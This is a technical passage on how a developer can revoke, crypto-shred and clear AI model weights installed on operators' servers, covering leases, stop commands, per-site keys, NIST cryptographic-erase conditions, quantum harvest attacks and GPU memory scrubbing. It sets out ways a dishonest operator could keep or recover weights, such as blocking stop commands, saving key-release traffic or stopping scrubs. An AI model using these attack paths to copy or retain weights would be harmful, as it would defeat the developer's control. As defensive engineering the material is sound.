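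Firewalls at hospitals and government offices often reject connections from outside, so it is more practical for the machines to check with the developer's server for commands. If they check every minute, a command reaches a cooperative site within about a minute. But anyone who steals the key the developer uses to sign commands can take every site offline at once, so the developer has to guard that key about as carefully as the keys to the weights.

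If the developer runs the broker, it can refuse a new key without anyone's help, but a stop command has to travel over the operator's network to a machine on the operator's power supply. A dishonest operator can therefore block the command and keep the machine running. The developer may not need a stop command if the operator is honest, since the operator can shut the model down after a phone call.

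The code therefore has to stop by default when it receives nothing, as it does under a lease. Adding a stop command doesn't shorten the worst case, because an operator who unplugs the network just after a renewal can still run the model until the lease expires.

A stop command usually shortens the time a machine can keep using the model. A machine with a 24-hour lease that it renews every 6 hours has, at a randomly chosen moment, an average of 21 hours left. If nine machines in ten receive the stop command within a minute, the average further use falls from 21 hours to about 2. But the average is a poor guide to the danger, because the operator who blocks the command is probably the one the developer most needs to cut off.

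Air-gapped sites can't receive commands or policy changes, so the developer has to wait for the lease to expire or send someone to the building.

### A suspected theft at one of three sites

Suppose a developer has installed the same model at a hospital, a ministry and a bank. Each machine has a 24-hour lease, which it renews every 6 hours. At 09:00 on Tuesday the developer sees in the broker's log that the broker released the ministry's data key at 02:14 to a processor that isn't in the ministry's inventory. The broker's policy required it to check the measurement and the ministry's credential but not the processor. The processor might be in a replacement server that nobody registered, or it might belong to a thief.

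The developer should first remove the ministry from the release policy for both new keys and renewals. This takes effect immediately, needs no cooperation and gives no warning until a machine next contacts the broker. The developer should also refuse the unknown processor at every site, in case the thief has credentials for the other sites.

The flaw could be in the image that all three sites run, so the developer also pauses new key releases to the hospital and the bank while it investigates. It keeps renewing their leases. A renewal contains a new deadline but no key, so a thief couldn't use it to decrypt the weights. The pause affects the hospital and the bank only if one of their machines has to restart.

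The developer next sends a stop command to the ministry's machines. The registered servers acknowledge it and shut down, but the unknown machine doesn't respond. Shutting down wipes memory that investigators might have wanted to examine, but a developer that fears for its weights will probably accept that loss. The developer then calls the ministry's administrators. It calls them only after the steps that don't depend on them, because the call would warn them if they were the suspects.

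If the unknown machine runs the approved code, the lease limits how long this can go on. The machine would have renewed at 08:14, so it stops by 08:14 on Wednesday, allowing for clock error and shutdown time. If the report was forged, the lease sets no limit.

The developer then records the revocation at its key management service. Cosmian's *Revoke*, a documentation page for key management software, describes a request in which the developer gives a reason. The server marks the key "compromised" if the reason is a key compromise, and "deactivated" if it is an ordinary one, such as the end of a contract. The developer can also enter the date of the compromise. If it doesn't, the server should use the date it first recorded the key, which in effect makes every past use of the key suspect. That is the cautious choice when nobody knows how long an intruder has had access. Changing the state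 at the server doesn't change copies of the key that machines already have. The developer should also test that its server refuses to release a key in either state.

### Why each site needs its own data key

In the example, the ministry had its own data key, which requires the developer to encrypt the whole model separately for each site. The developer can avoid this extra work by giving all sites the same encrypted files and the same data key *K*, and wrapping *K* under a different wrapping key for each site. It can then disable one site's wrapping key and leave the others working. But once *K* has been released to the ministry, a thief who extracts it there can use it to decrypt files from the hospital or the bank.

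| Arrangement | Files that a key stolen at the ministry can decrypt | What the developer must re-encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| One data key, one wrapping key | All three sites' | All three sites' weights |
| One data key, three wrapping keys | All three sites' | All three sites' weights |
| Three data keys | The ministry's | The ministry's weights |

With a separate data key for each site, the developer can replace the ministry's key without interrupting the hospital or the bank. If the stolen key turns up, the developer knows which site it came from. When a contract ends, the developer can destroy that site's key, a method known as crypto-shredding, while the other sites keep running.

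The weights are the same at every site even if each site has its own key, so a thief who decrypts the ministry's files gets the same model that runs at the hospital and the bank.

### What re-encryption achieves

To re-encrypt the ministry's copy, the developer generates a new data key, encrypts the weights with it, sends the new files to the site and has the operator delete the old ones. Sending the files for a 930 GiB model takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Replacing only the wrapping key would be much faster, but it wouldn't help if the thief already has the data key.

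Re-encryption adds little if the thief copied only the encrypted files, because the broker's refusal already protects the weights.

If the thief took the data key but not the files, quickly re-encrypting the files with a new key is worthwhile because the old key can't open the new files. This works only if the old files, including those in backups, are deleted before the thief returns, and the developer has to rely on the ministry to delete them.

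The methods in this section cannot stop a thief who has the plaintext weights, or the encrypted files and their key. Each method works by withholding something or by instructing code that the developer approved, but the thief needs nothing more from the developer and can run the model on other code. Re-encrypting the weights does not affect the stolen copy. The developer can then try to find that copy, or release a better model so that the stolen one loses value.

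The cost of hardware provides some protection. Solicitors Journal (2026) argues that a thief would need the resources of a large corporation or a nation state to run a frontier model, and notes that such states are among the main worries. This may overstate the barrier, because a trillion-parameter model would fit on two of NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, which are expensive but affordable for many companies.

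### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer may also have to end access because a government orders it to. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for customers worldwide. Mythos 5 was its most advanced model and was initially open only to a small group of trusted customers. Fable 5, a general version with more restrictions, had launched the week before. According to Solicitors Journal, Anthropic was reportedly responding to a US export control directive, issued on national security grounds, that required it to limit the models to US nationals, even among its own staff. By 15 June the specific concern was still unclear, and the journal thought the matter might be resolved quickly.

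According to the article, Anthropic could do this because companies provide such models as a service over the internet and don't distribute them as software. The article doesn't mention copies on partners' machines. The episode is therefore evidence of how quickly a developer can end access on servers it controls, but it provides little evidence about installed copies.

The same order would have been harder to follow if the model had been installed on operators' machines. The broker could have stopped issuing keys that day, but machines with 24-hour leases could have kept running until the next day unless their operators obeyed a stop command. Most operators would have had a legal reason to obey, so in that respect an export order is easier to enforce than a cutoff after a theft.

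The nationality condition is harder to enforce. An attestation report identifies the software and the processor but not the person typing the prompt. In NVIDIA's trust model the customer, as data owner, decides which users may call the model. A developer under such an order would have to either trust each customer to exclude foreign users or cut off every site. Anthropic chose the equivalent of a full cutoff for its own service.

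Whether a developer owes the customer compensation for using these methods depends on their contract. Solicitors Journal reports that AI vendors' standard terms mostly favour the vendor. Many let the vendor suspend the service when the law requires it, and they often treat a government order as force majeure, an outside event that excuses the vendor from performing while the customer still has to pay. The journal suggests that large customers negotiate terms requiring the vendor to give proper notice, try to overcome the disruption and resume service quickly.

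A duty to give notice before withdrawing an installed model could hinder the withdrawal, because it gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. A contract could require notice when a model retires but waive it when the developer suspects a compromise or the law requires an immediate stop. It could also require the operator to keep the route for stop commands open. The operator could still close it, but the developer could then treat that as a breach.

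### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each developer that installs weights on other people's hardware currently has to write its release conditions in whatever format its broker accepts. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an attempt at a common format. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed, and the developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

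The exchange resembles the key release that NVIDIA describes. Each time, before sending the data key, the broker also checks whether trust in the hardware has been revoked.

Help Net Security doesn't explain how WCM withdraws access from a workload that already has the key. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation blog post *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (23 September 2026) that the release decision also has to survive software updates, and he discusses keeping the authorisation current separately. Whatever the manifest contains, a running copy will stop only if the approved code checks its permission again and shuts down when the check fails.

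OPAQUE has published WCM as a developer preview, with a specification, a Python software kit and a public suite of 91 tests. All 91 pass, but they test the protocol's logic against artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing the suite therefore doesn't establish that a real broker would reject a real chip whose certificate the manufacturer had revoked.

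OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Help Net Security reports the company's account but no outside replication. The company also says that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps with a release policy because an auditor who can rebuild the software exactly can check that an approved measurement belongs to the published source code. However, both builds come from the same implementation, and Siddique's post argues that an open format needs independent implementations.

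The format doesn't protect against extracted signing keys. Help Net Security points out that if an attacker takes the key out of the authorised chip, the attacker's signatures look the same as the chip's. OPAQUE refers readers to research on such physical attacks and doesn't claim a defence.

A developer that adopts WCM would need to test revocation on its own hardware before relying on it. It could install the model on a spare server, start serving it, and remove the server from the policy. It should then repeat the test with the server's network connection blocked and time how long the model keeps answering local requests.

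## Crypto-shredding: destroying the key instead of the files

In crypto-shredding, the developer destroys every copy of the data key, so nobody, including the developer, can decrypt the files. A key broker that only refuses to release the key still has it, and someone can later undo the refusal by changing the policy, restoring an old database or breaking into the key service.

Destroying a 32-byte key for AES-256, a widely used cipher, is faster than overwriting a trillion-byte model. Speed is only a minor benefit, though, because overwriting one copy at two gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes. The greater benefit is that destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and copies that the operator hid. An operator who overwrites the model instead has to erase each copy separately, and the developer can't tell whether the operator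 has found and disclosed them all. With crypto-shredding, the developer doesn't need to inspect the operator's disks, but it has to account for every place where the key has been.

Crypto-shredding leaves the encrypted files in place, so its security depends on the strength of the encryption. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher at a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years, and AES-256 has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys.

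### NIST's conditions

NIST calls the method cryptographic erase and covers it in the current edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published as a draft in July 2025 and in final form that September. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) write mainly about drives that encrypt everything they store and keep the key inside the drive. With an installed model, by contrast, the operator has the ciphertext and the developer tries to keep the key elsewhere. But Chandramouli and Hibbard also consider cloud storage, where the owner of the data can't reach the physical disks, and conclude that cryptographic erase may be the only workable method there. A developer with weights on an operator's disks is in much the same position.

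The draft lists the circumstances in which an organisation should consider the method.

| Condition in the July 2025 draft | What it requires for weights at a site |
|---|---|
| Encryption came before storage for all the data, including virtual copies | The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems, and no software at the site writes them to disk in plaintext |
| The organisation knows where the keys are and can erase those places | The developer has a list of every system that has stored the keys |
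| The organisation erases all copies of the data's encryption keys | The list includes backups, the machine that first encrypted the weights, and every virtual machine that received the key |
| The organisation can also erase the wrapping keys | The developer can destroy the site's wrapping key without destroying keys that other sites need |
| The user can identify and use the erase command | The key service has a command that destroys a key and doesn't merely disable it |

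Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against crypto-shredding if sensitive data was on the device before someone turned on encryption, or if nobody knows whether it was. If a developer lets an operator test a model with plaintext weights and then replaces them with encrypted files, the disk may still hold traces of the plaintext, which destroying the key does not remove. The same problem arises if the serving software writes a converted copy of the weights to unencrypted storage.

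They are also cautious about keys kept outside the device, in a backup or in escrow (where a third party holds a copy for safety), because such a key might decrypt the data years later. They advise organisations to rely on cryptographic erase in these cases only when highly confident about how and where the outside copies were stored and managed. They have a similar concern about software-only encryption products, which often store keys in the file system, where other programs can reach them. Unless an organisation is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed all of them, they recommend combining cryptographic erase with another method.

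The wrapping also has to be as strong as the encryption it protects. Suppose a developer wraps a 256-bit data key with a key computed directly from a password of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, and a computer that tests a billion per second can try them all in three and a half minutes. Even after the developer destroys the wrapping key, an operator who kept the wrapped data key can recreate the wrapping key by guessing the password.

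The final text of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines crypto-shredding more broadly than the draft did. The draft covered the key that encrypts the media and the key that protects that key. In the final definition, given in NIST's online glossary under *CE*, "key sanitization is applied to one or more keys" that keep the data confidential. NIST's announcement lists this wider range of keys among the changes since the 2014 edition. The new edition also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for how to erase a key, and clarifies when keys managed outside the device are "potentially acceptable". Keys for installed weights are usually managed outside the device, so a developer that claims to follow the guidance should expect to justify how it manages them.

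According to a summary by BitRaser, a vendor of data-erasure software, the final conditions require cryptography with a strength of at least 128 bits, and data stored in plaintext needs a different method. The organisation must erase all related keys, including wrapping keys and keys used to derive others. Keys that are backed up, escrowed or stored externally may still make the method unsuitable. The final text appears close to the draft on these points.

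### Destroying one site's keys

The hospital, the ministry and the bank from the earlier example each have their own data key and wrapping key. Suppose the bank's contract ends on 1 March. The developer also has a root key *R*, which never leaves its key management service and encrypts the wrapping keys for storage.

| | Hospital | Ministry | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, at the site | *C*₁ = Enc(*K*₁, *W*) | *C*₂ = Enc(*K*₂, *W*) | *C*₃ = Enc(*K*₃, *W*) |
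| Wrapped data key, at the site | *L*₁ = Enc(*M*₁, *K*₁) | *L*₂ = Enc(*M*₂, *K*₂) | *L*₃ = Enc(*M*₃, *K*₃) |
| Stored wrapping key, at the developer | Enc(*R*, *M*₁) | Enc(*R*, *M*₂) | Enc(*R*, *M*₃) |

Anyone with *K*₃ can open the bank's files, and so can anyone who gets the key service to apply *M*₃ to *L*₃. Even if *M*₃ is gone from the service, someone who can use *R* can recover it from a stored copy of Enc(*R*, *M*₃). The developer can't destroy *R* because the hospital and the ministry still depend on it, so it has to destroy *K*₃, *M*₃ and every stored copy of Enc(*R*, *M*₃). It can leave *L*₃ on the bank's disks, which the developer doesn't control, because *L*₃ is useless without *M*₃.

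Replacing wrapping keys over the years adds to the number of keys that must be destroyed. If the developer replaced *M*₃ with a new key last summer, the bank may still have the old version of *L*₃, wrapped under the old *M*₃, so both wrapping keys must be destroyed. For the same reason, Chandramouli and Hibbard ask drive makers to describe how they handle earlier versions of a key after rewrapping.

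Once the developer has destroyed all these keys, the bank's encrypted files are unreadable wherever they are stored, and the hospital and the ministry are unaffected.

This fails if all three sites share one data key *K*, because the other two sites still need it. To shred the bank's copy, the developer first has to re-encrypt the weights under new keys for the hospital and the ministry and send each of them the new files. It can destroy *K* only after both have switched. If the ministry is air-gapped, someone may have to carry the new files there on disks.

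The same problem can be less obvious if a developer computes each data key from one master secret *S* and the site's name, so that it has only one secret to store. Deleting *K*₃ then achieves nothing, since anyone with *S* can compute it again. The developer can fix this by computing *K*₁ and *K*₂, storing them separately, and destroying *S*.

A copy of the bank's key left in the developer's own systems is dangerous, even though the developer has the weights anyway, because a key is much easier to steal. An intruder who copies the weights has to move a trillion bytes past the developer's monitoring, but an employee could write *K*₃ on a piece of paper and sell it to the bank, which already has the encrypted weights.

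### Keys that survive the deletion

If a virtual machine at the bank received *K*₃ before 1 March, it still has the key, regardless of what the developer deletes. The developer could wait for the machine's last lease to expire before counting the key as destroyed, but the expiry shows only that approved code should have erased *K*₃. Proof that a particular device deleted the key has to come from that device. Destroying keys also doesn't remove the plaintext weights in the device's memory.

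**Sealed copies.** If an image seals the data key to disk, the developer cannot destroy the sealing key, because the chip and the approved code can recreate it whenever they need it. If the bank kept an old disk image, it could start the approved software on the same processor and the software would unseal *K*₃. The lease record might stop the software from serving requests, but the key would still exist. A developer that intends to use crypto-shredding should therefore not let its images seal the data key.

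If the key management service runs in the bank's building, as in NVIDIA's reference implementation, the bank controls the hardware that stores *M*₃ and probably controls the backups too, so the developer again depends on the bank's honesty. The developer could avoid this by keeping the wrapping keys in its own service.

**Backups and waiting periods.** Cloud key services commonly wait days or weeks after a customer requests a key's deletion before deleting it, so that the customer can reverse a mistake. The service usually refuses to use the key in the meantime, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's account, can cancel the request. Backups can preserve the key for longer. Suppose the service waits 30 days and keeps its backups for 60. If the developer requests the deletion on 1 March, the service deletes *M*₃ on 31 March, but a backup made that morning still contains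 the key until the backup expires on 30 May. For about three months after the contract ends, the developer can truthfully report only that the key is disabled.

A developer can shorten this delay considerably by leaving site keys out of its backups and choosing the shortest waiting period the service allows. Backups and waiting periods protect customers who would lose their data if they lost the key, but the developer still has the original weights. If it deletes *K*₁ by accident, the hospital's machines can't restart until the developer sends them newly encrypted files, which takes a few hours.

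If the developer's backups have to include the key entries, it can encrypt each site's entries under a separate backup key and destroy that key too. The backup key must then be stored somewhere that nobody backs up. Every key hierarchy ends in at least one key like this, and the developer has to trust the device that stores it.

### Verification, validation and the certificate

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the erasing technique completed successfully. For methods that use software commands, this involves looking at the completion status, any errors and the health of the device. Validation means checking whether the target data is inaccessible, and it ends in a decision to accept the result or try something stronger. BitRaser's summary of the final text also includes both steps.

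For the bank's keys, verification is easy. The key service's log shows that it deleted *M*₃ on 31 March without errors, and an attempt to unwrap *L*₃ fails. Validation takes longer, because the person responsible has to ask about backups, sealed copies, old wrapping keys and machines that are still running. The draft warns that an organisation may have defined an erasure's scope too narrowly. A developer makes this error if it deletes *M*₃ but forgets that the build server still has *K*₃, and every check of the deletion command still passes.

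A successful completion status can also mislead. The draft includes a sample statement for a fictional drive, to show manufacturers what to disclose. If this drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. Its "success" status therefore doesn't guarantee that it overwrote the key. It is worth asking the supplier of a key service whether the service's success status guarantees this.

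After the checks, the organisation fills in a certificate for each item. The draft's certificate was designed for disks and tapes, but a developer could adapt it to keys, as in this example for the bank.

| Field in NIST's certificate | Possible entry for the bank |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, serial number | Key service and its version; identifiers of *K*₃ and of every version of *M*₃; hashes of the encrypted files |
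| Method and technique | Purge (NIST's term for erasure that withstands laboratory recovery), by cryptographic erase |
| Tool and version | The deletion command and the software release that ran it |
| Verification method | Deletion log; failed attempt to unwrap *L*₃ |
| Data backups (optional in the draft) | Each backup that contained the keys, and the date it expired |
| People responsible | Name, position, date, place, contact details and signature of those who verified and validated |

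Developers should treat the optional field for backups as compulsory. According to BitRaser, organisations are also expected under the final text to record encryption settings, how they handled the keys, and how they dealt with errors.

The developer signs most of this certificate because its own staff destroyed the keys, and an outside auditor can check the entries against the key service's logs. If the operator had overwritten its own disks instead, the operator would sign the certificate and the developer would have to take its word. Even with crypto-shredding, the developer relies on the bank's account of anything that happened on the bank's machines after they received *K*₃.

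Even an accurate certificate covers only the items listed on it. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that if an organisation hasn't tracked its media from the day it acquired them, its records can show that it erased particular items, but not that it is erasing everything. For keys, this means the developer has to start its list on the day it generates *K*₃, because it can't reliably reconstruct the list when the contract ends.

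### Retiring a model without losing it

When a developer retires a model, it may want to make its partners' copies unreadable while keeping its own. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison. The company wants to be able to make old models available again, let researchers study them, and take precautions in case models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

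Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. The commitment concerns Anthropic's own copies of the weights and doesn't mention copies at partners' sites.

If the archive and the sites share a data key, the developer cannot make the partners' old files unreadable without also losing the archived model. The developer can avoid this by encrypting the archive under a separate key, *K*₀, which it never releases to any site. When it retires the model, it destroys *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ with their wrapping keys and keeps *K*₀. If a former partner later needs the old model, for example to reproduce a medical result, the developer decrypts the archive, encrypts the weights under a new key and installs them again.

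Losing a site key means a few hours of file transfer, but losing the archive key, *K*₀, could mean losing the model for good. So *K*₀ needs several backups in different places and long waiting periods before anyone can delete it, while a site key should have neither. A developer that puts all its keys under one backup policy will either leave *K*₀ without these protections or wrongly apply them to the site keys.

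The promise also lasts only as long as the company does. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over. That would probably mean giving a third party the archived files and the archive key, which is the kind of escrow that NIST's guidance treats with caution. Using separate keys limits the danger to the archive, because *K*₀ can't decrypt any file that a partner kept. But the third party would still have a complete, usable copy of the weights, which the developer would have to protect as carefully as its own.

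### Ciphertext the operator saved

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted files untouched, and an operator can keep them for decades. NIST currently defines data as sanitized when access to it is infeasible "for a given level of effort", and access may take less effort in 2045 than it does today.

The broker releases *K*₃ by encrypting it to the machine's public key and sending it to the site. Today's common methods for this, RSA and elliptic curves, rest on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve with Shor's algorithm, though nobody is publicly known to have built one. Such a computer would not threaten the file encryption much, because the best known general quantum attack on a cipher, Grover's algorithm, would still need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to search 2²⁵⁶ keys, which is far out of reach.

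The attack needs patience but no flaw in the TEE:

1. While the contract is running, the operator saves the encrypted weights and records the messages of one key release, which pass through its own network.
2. On 1 March the developer destroys every key it knows of and completes its certificate.
3. Years later, the operator uses a quantum computer to calculate the private key from the public key in the recorded messages.
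4. With the private key it decrypts the recorded answer from the broker and obtains *K*₃.
5. It decrypts the saved files.

The recorded message is in effect another copy of the data key, with weaker encryption, that the developer can't erase. An operator needs only one such recording and gets a new chance to make it each time the machines restart. If the developer wraps data keys with an RSA public key, the operator doesn't need to record the traffic, because *L*₃ on its disk is open to the same attack. Wrapping with a symmetric 256-bit key protects *L*₃ from this attack.

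How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A commercial competitor would gain little from a fifteen-year-old model, and storing a trillion bytes for that long is cheap but has an uncertain reward. The concern is greater for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since that knowledge may stay dangerous for longer than the model stays competitive.

A developer can protect the key in transit with a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. NIST standardised one, called ML-KEM, in 2024, and engineers often combine it with an elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker has to break both. Every connection that carries the key needs this protection, including the one the developer uses to first load keys into a service on the operator's premises. The protection also has to be in place before the first release, because upgrading the protocol later doesn't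 protect a key if the operator has already recorded its conventional exchange.

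## Clearing decrypted weights from memory and disks

Destroying the keys leaves the decrypted weights in the memory of a machine that is serving the model, and the machine's software may have written parts of them to disk. To withdraw the copy, the developer also has to know where the decrypted data went and what removes it.

### The path of the weights through a server

In a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU, the weights usually take this path:

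1. Software in the virtual machine reads the encrypted files and decrypts them into the machine's private memory.
2. It encrypts them again under a session key that it shares with the GPU, and places the result in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both can reach. The host can read this buffer too, but Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that it contains only encrypted data.
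3. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where the model runs.

After the weights are loaded, plaintext copies can exist in both CPU and GPU memory. The operating system and the serving software can also create unintended copies.

| Place | How the weights get there | What remains after the virtual machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Loading, or overflow when GPU memory runs short | Ciphertext, whose key the processor discards |
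| Transfer buffers | Every copy between CPU and GPU | Ciphertext under the session key |
| GPU memory | The model runs from it | Plaintext on an H100, until the GPU overwrites it |
| Swap file | The operating system moves memory to disk to free space | Plaintext, unless the virtual machine encrypts its swap |
| Crash dump | The system saves memory to disk so that engineers can study a failure | Plaintext, unless the virtual machine encrypts the dump |
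| Snapshot | The operator saves the state of the virtual machine | Ciphertext for memory; for disks, whatever the virtual machine had written |
| Local cache | The serving software saves converted weights so that it can start faster | Plaintext, unless the software encrypts the cache |

The developer controls the swap file, the crash dump and the cache because it builds the virtual machine's image. It can switch off swap and crash dumps. For the cache, the image can generate a random key at each start, keep that key only in protected memory and encrypt all temporary storage with it. The key disappears when the machine stops, even in a power cut, and an old copy of the disk cannot be decrypted because the key was never on it. But the software has to rebuild its cache after every restart.

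The developer shouldn't assume that the platform clears decrypted weights. NVIDIA's design for containers places storage outside the trust boundary, and NVIDIA tells applications to use their own confidential storage. In NIST's draft guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard don't cover the search for stray copies either, because they presume that an organisation can identify where its information is.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on their session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. If the exchange is conventional, someone who records it and the buffer's contents could eventually decrypt them, as with a recorded key release.

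### CPU memory

Server memory stores bits as electric charge, which takes time to drain after the power goes off. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) measured this by writing known patterns into the memory of six computers made between 1999 and 2007, cutting the power and counting the bits that had changed. At normal operating temperature, the patterns disappeared completely after 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the computer. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes. They also recovered disk-encryption keys from data left in memory.

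Confidential virtual machines have largely solved this problem for CPU memory. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory with a temporary key unique to that machine. It destroys the key when the machine ends, which in effect cryptographically erases the memory. Data may remain in the chips afterward, but only as ciphertext.

The processor destroys the key only when the virtual machine ends, so a paused machine keeps its key.

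### GPU memory

The H100, the first NVIDIA data-centre GPU with confidential computing, stores the weights in its own memory as plaintext. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the memory chips share a package with the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to read them directly. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack as highly impractical. The GPU therefore relies on a firewall to keep the host out of the protected region, which can cover about 90% of the memory.

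As a result, the GPU has no key it could discard to make the weights unreadable. This is easy to miss because Nertney and Mandakolathur mention temporary keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories" that disappear at teardown or reset. On an H100, destroying the session keys ends the encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU but doesn't change the weights. The GPU has to overwrite the weights, a step known as scrubbing.

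While the virtual machine is running, NVIDIA's driver sends a signed scrub command whenever it frees memory that needs clearing. A security processor on the GPU called SEC2 checks the signature before it overwrites the memory, so the host can't alter the command on the way. The GPU also scrubs itself on a reset, when it deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before that memory becomes visible to the rest of the server.

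Gu and colleagues studied the scrub commands by modifying NVIDIA's kernel driver, the only open-source part of the system. They intercepted the function that signs the commands and traced each call back to the GPU's memory manager. This is good evidence that the driver requests scrubbing through a protected channel, but it doesn't show what remains in memory afterwards.

They also found that the signal reporting a finished command passes unprotected through memory that the host can change, because SEC2 can decrypt and verify messages but can't encrypt them. A dishonest host might therefore make the driver treat scrubbing as finished when it wasn't. The researchers call this a possible risk and don't demonstrate an attack. A year later, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) still listed these signals among the information exposed to the host.

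If an operator manages to stop a scrub, the weights are still behind the firewall, which the operator can remove only by turning off confidential mode. The GPU applies that change only after a reset, and the reset wipes the memory. Protection against leftover weights on an H100 therefore depends mostly on the reset working as NVIDIA describes.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that it does, because NVIDIA's firmware is proprietary. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the design from patents, and found that the patents and an NVIDIA presentation differ on which of two processors on the chip switches on confidential mode. They consider this difference harmless because NVIDIA's design trusts both processors.

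How a session ends determines which of these protections apply.

| How the session ends | CPU memory | GPU memory (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned shutdown | The processor destroys the key | The driver cleans up the GPU before the virtual machine closes |
| The host kills the virtual machine | The processor destroys the key | Weights can remain behind the firewall until the next reset |
| Power cut | The processor loses the key | The charge drains away |
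| The host pauses the virtual machine | Key and encrypted weights remain | Weights remain behind the firewall |

In 2008, Halderman and colleagues tested ordinary memory modules, which anyone could unplug, so their results don't show how quickly GPU memory loses its charge once the power is off. It seems unlikely that an operator without a laboratory could recover the weights before the charge drains.

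**Other makers' GPUs.** *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khan, 2024) showed that some GPUs left one program's data in local memory, a small and fast working area, where a second program could read it. GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination leaked data this way, but the NVIDIA devices tested did not. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a program, which added up to about 181 MB for one query to a language model with seven billion parameters. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer to another user.

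Manufacturers have since released fixes for at least some of these products. The researchers recovered answers, not weights, and did not attack a confidential mode, so the result doesn't imply that an H100 leaks. But the affected GPUs ran their programs correctly, so users had no reason to suspect that anything remained in memory.

Even an honest operator can't prove that a confidential GPU's memory is empty by reading it from the host while confidential mode is on, because the GPU's firewall blocks the host from the protected memory. The firewall also returns zero for registers it hides, so a zero doesn't show that a register is empty. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on each of two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. On the confidential GPU, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and most of those zeros came from the firewall.

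### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. The differences NVIDIA documents between these generations are mainly in how many GPUs one protected session can cover and which connections carry encrypted data.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall on the H100 | The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory chips | NVIDIA says it protects memory and register states |
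| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted in the multi-GPU mode | Inside one security domain |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Bounce buffers | Bounce buffers, or direct encryption with a compatible CPU | Inside one security domain |
| GPUs in one protected session | One or eight | Up to eight in the design; one in the August 2025 release | 72 |

A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the number of GPUs in a virtual machine matters. According to its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) supports eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine but only one Blackwell GPU, a limit it calls temporary. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the eight-GPU Blackwell mode in a white paper from the same month. A developer planning an installation should therefore check which mode its software release supports.

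Encrypting the links between GPUs protects data in transit while the model runs, but not what stays in memory when the session ends. Encrypted memory is more useful for teardown. Among the Blackwell cards in its release notes, NVIDIA mentions it only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory sits outside the GPU's package. If that card discards its memory key at reset, any leftover weights become unreadable, as they do in CPU memory. NVIDIA doesn't mention memory encryption for the larger B200, so it is safest to assume that the B200 has to scrub its memory as an H100 does.

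According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system protects execution, memory and register states, but this claim is about isolation while the model runs, not about clearing the weights afterwards. A developer would need to ask NVIDIA whether the memory is encrypted, what a reset clears, and whether a reset covers the whole rack.

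Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA, so a one-terabyte model fits on four of them and a full rack could hold up to 18 copies. At the peak rate of 22 TB per second, a GPU could overwrite all its memory in about 13 milliseconds. But the developer needs every GPU to do this, including any that failed and that a technician has already removed from the rack.

Rubin systems can also keep the KV cache on shared storage after a GPU has finished with it. Clearing the GPUs won't remove this customer data, so the data owner has to arrange its deletion.

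### Overwriting flash storage

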